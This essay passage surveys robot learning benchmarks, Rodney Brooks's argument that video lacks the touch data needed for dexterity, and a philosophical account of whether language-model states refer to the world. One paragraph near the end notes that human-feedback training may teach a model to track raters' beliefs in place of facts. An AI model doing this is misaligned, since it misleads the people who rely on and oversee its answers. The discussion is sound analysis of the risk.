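To train such a model, people usually steer a robot through a task many times, and the training program adjusts the network's weights until it produces similar movements. *X2Real* (2026) also describes "world action models", which learn how the scene will change as well as how to move. A robot using either kind of model has something like the links Harnad asked for, since the word "bread" affects which object it reaches for.

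Success rates depend heavily on whether a robot has practised the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models on tasks for which they had received no training. *WLA³* (2026) tested models on six tasks they had trained on, after changing the lighting, the background or the positions of objects. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) includes results for ACT, an older and simpler method of learning by imitation:

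| Test | Model | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Five models, including π0.5 | No training on the tasks | At most 30% on any task |
| *WLA³* | π0.5 | Trained on the tasks, changed surroundings | 66% |
| *WLA³* | WLA³ | Trained on the tasks, changed surroundings | 82% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | ACT | Familiar conditions | 18% (9 of 50) |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | ACT | Unfamiliar conditions | 8% (3 of 40) |

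The 82% comes from the model's own developers. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded about two-thirds of the time on tasks it had trained on, but never more than 30% of the time on any task it hadn't. The tasks and set-ups differed between these two results, so the comparison is rough. Changes that a person would hardly notice can also hurt a robot's performance. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or the objects' starting positions usually matters more than changing the lighting or background.

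The five models in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* differed in design but tended to fail in the same ways. Their success was close to zero on tasks that required judging what the available space allowed. These shared weaknesses may come from something other than their design, such as the kind of data they all learned from.

Small tests can also mislead. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people at seven universities compare seven models on real robot arms. The testers chose their own tasks and scenes and did not know which models they were comparing. After 4,284 runs, the researchers concluded that the usual tests, with a few fixed tasks in a few settings, could not rank general-purpose models reliably. Three of the researchers had helped create the top-ranked model, which makes the blind testing especially important.

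*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, draws much of its evidence from the developers themselves. Pinker's example of putting away the dishes has been partly achieved. The company Figure has shown a humanoid robot moving plates, bowls and glasses between a sink, a dishwasher and cabinets, but it did not handle forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots were further along with laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success in folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

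Robots do much better when people can arrange the surroundings for them, or when small errors don't matter. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that some warehouse robots pick up and move items with over 99% reliability. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without trouble, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

These results reverse the order Brooks expected in 1990, when he thought language and reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could perceive and act. Computers now reason well about mathematics, while robots still struggle in kitchens. Dreyfus's distinction between know-how and stated facts holds up better, because a model can explain how to fold a shirt without being able to control an arm that folds one. But this doesn't show that machines can't learn practical skills, because developers found trillions of words already on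 the web, whereas they have to record most robot movements themselves.

### Brooks on dexterity without touch

Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots on video of people at work, which could provide much more data. Figure argues that everyday video is suitable because a humanoid robot sees and moves much as a person does. Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they do things like folding T-shirts. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" that such robots will soon do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but Figure and Tesla have at least as much at stake.

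His argument has three parts:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had found good ways of capturing and preparing the data. Speech systems, for example, usually received sound already divided into frequency bands, using methods developed for the telephone.
2. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch.
3. People depend on touch for skilled work with their hands. A hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

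He therefore thinks video leaves out information the robots need. He illustrates this with recordings from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

The first part is the weakest, because some later networks have learned to recognise speech from the raw sound wave. Learning may sometimes replace the engineers' preparation of data, but it can't recover a signal that nobody recorded. The match demonstration only partly supports Brooks, because the woman did light the match, and a household robot that took half a minute to do the same might still be useful. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had spent her life learning to use her fingers with the help of touch, advantages the robots would not have.

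Video may also reveal some forces indirectly, as when a cushion dents under a hand. The developers' best evidence comes from tasks that seem to require touch. In his essay, Brooks cited fifteen challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old can do. By February 2026, Physical Intelligence had tried several of them and succeeded about 52% of the time on average. One was unlocking a door with a key, which Holson had considered extremely hard, especially without force sensing. These results suggest that cameras can sometimes make up for missing touch. But the company's robots were arms with simple grippers, and they learned from demonstrations of the particular tasks, so the results don't suggest that a humanoid will become dexterous by watching people.

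Amazon's Vulcan is better evidence for Brooks. It handles both books and bags of sweets in a warehouse at close to human speed, and Amazon introduced it as its first robot with a sense of touch. Touch probably makes dexterity easier, but how much touch a robot needs is still unclear. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

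If Brooks is right about touch, faster computers will not be enough, but engineers may not have to build in knowledge of how objects behave, because a robot with good sensors might learn it. Brooks also thinks the robots may need a different architecture. Their networks usually turn the current sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This suggestion differs from his design for Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans without a plan.

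### Whether a model's states refer to anything

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a system's internal states can refer to the world even if the system has no senses. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, including a connection to perception and movement, and consider reference the most important. They argue that reference depends on causal history. For example, a thermostat's metal strip bends as the room warms, and the manufacturer put it there for that reason, so its bending represents temperature even though the thermostat experiences nothing.

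After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. People tend to prefer true answers, so this further training may give the model's states a function beyond keeping track of words, which might seem to be their only function after training on text prediction alone. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière rely heavily on this further training, though they think some models can achieve reference in limited domains without it. The network that kept track of an Othello board from lists of moves may be an example.

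People can reward a model only for what seems true to them, so training may teach it to track their beliefs instead of the facts. This is less of a problem when the reward depends on something a computer can check, such as whether a program works. People also rely on others for most of what they know about distant places, yet they can still refer to those places. The causal account is therefore plausible, but it makes reference a matter of degree, with stronger reference on subjects where training corrected the model's errors.

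Mollo and Millière do not say whether language models understand anything. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that the models already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world. The research on cities and colours supports that premise, but the conclusion follows only if representing the world's structure is enough for understanding, which Searle denied with his Chinese room argument. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" to prevent disputes that are only about words.

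Better robots will not settle this question. No robot yet comes close to passing Harnad's stricter version of Turing's test. If one did pass, and put away the dishes perfectly when asked, Searle could still deny that it understood the request.
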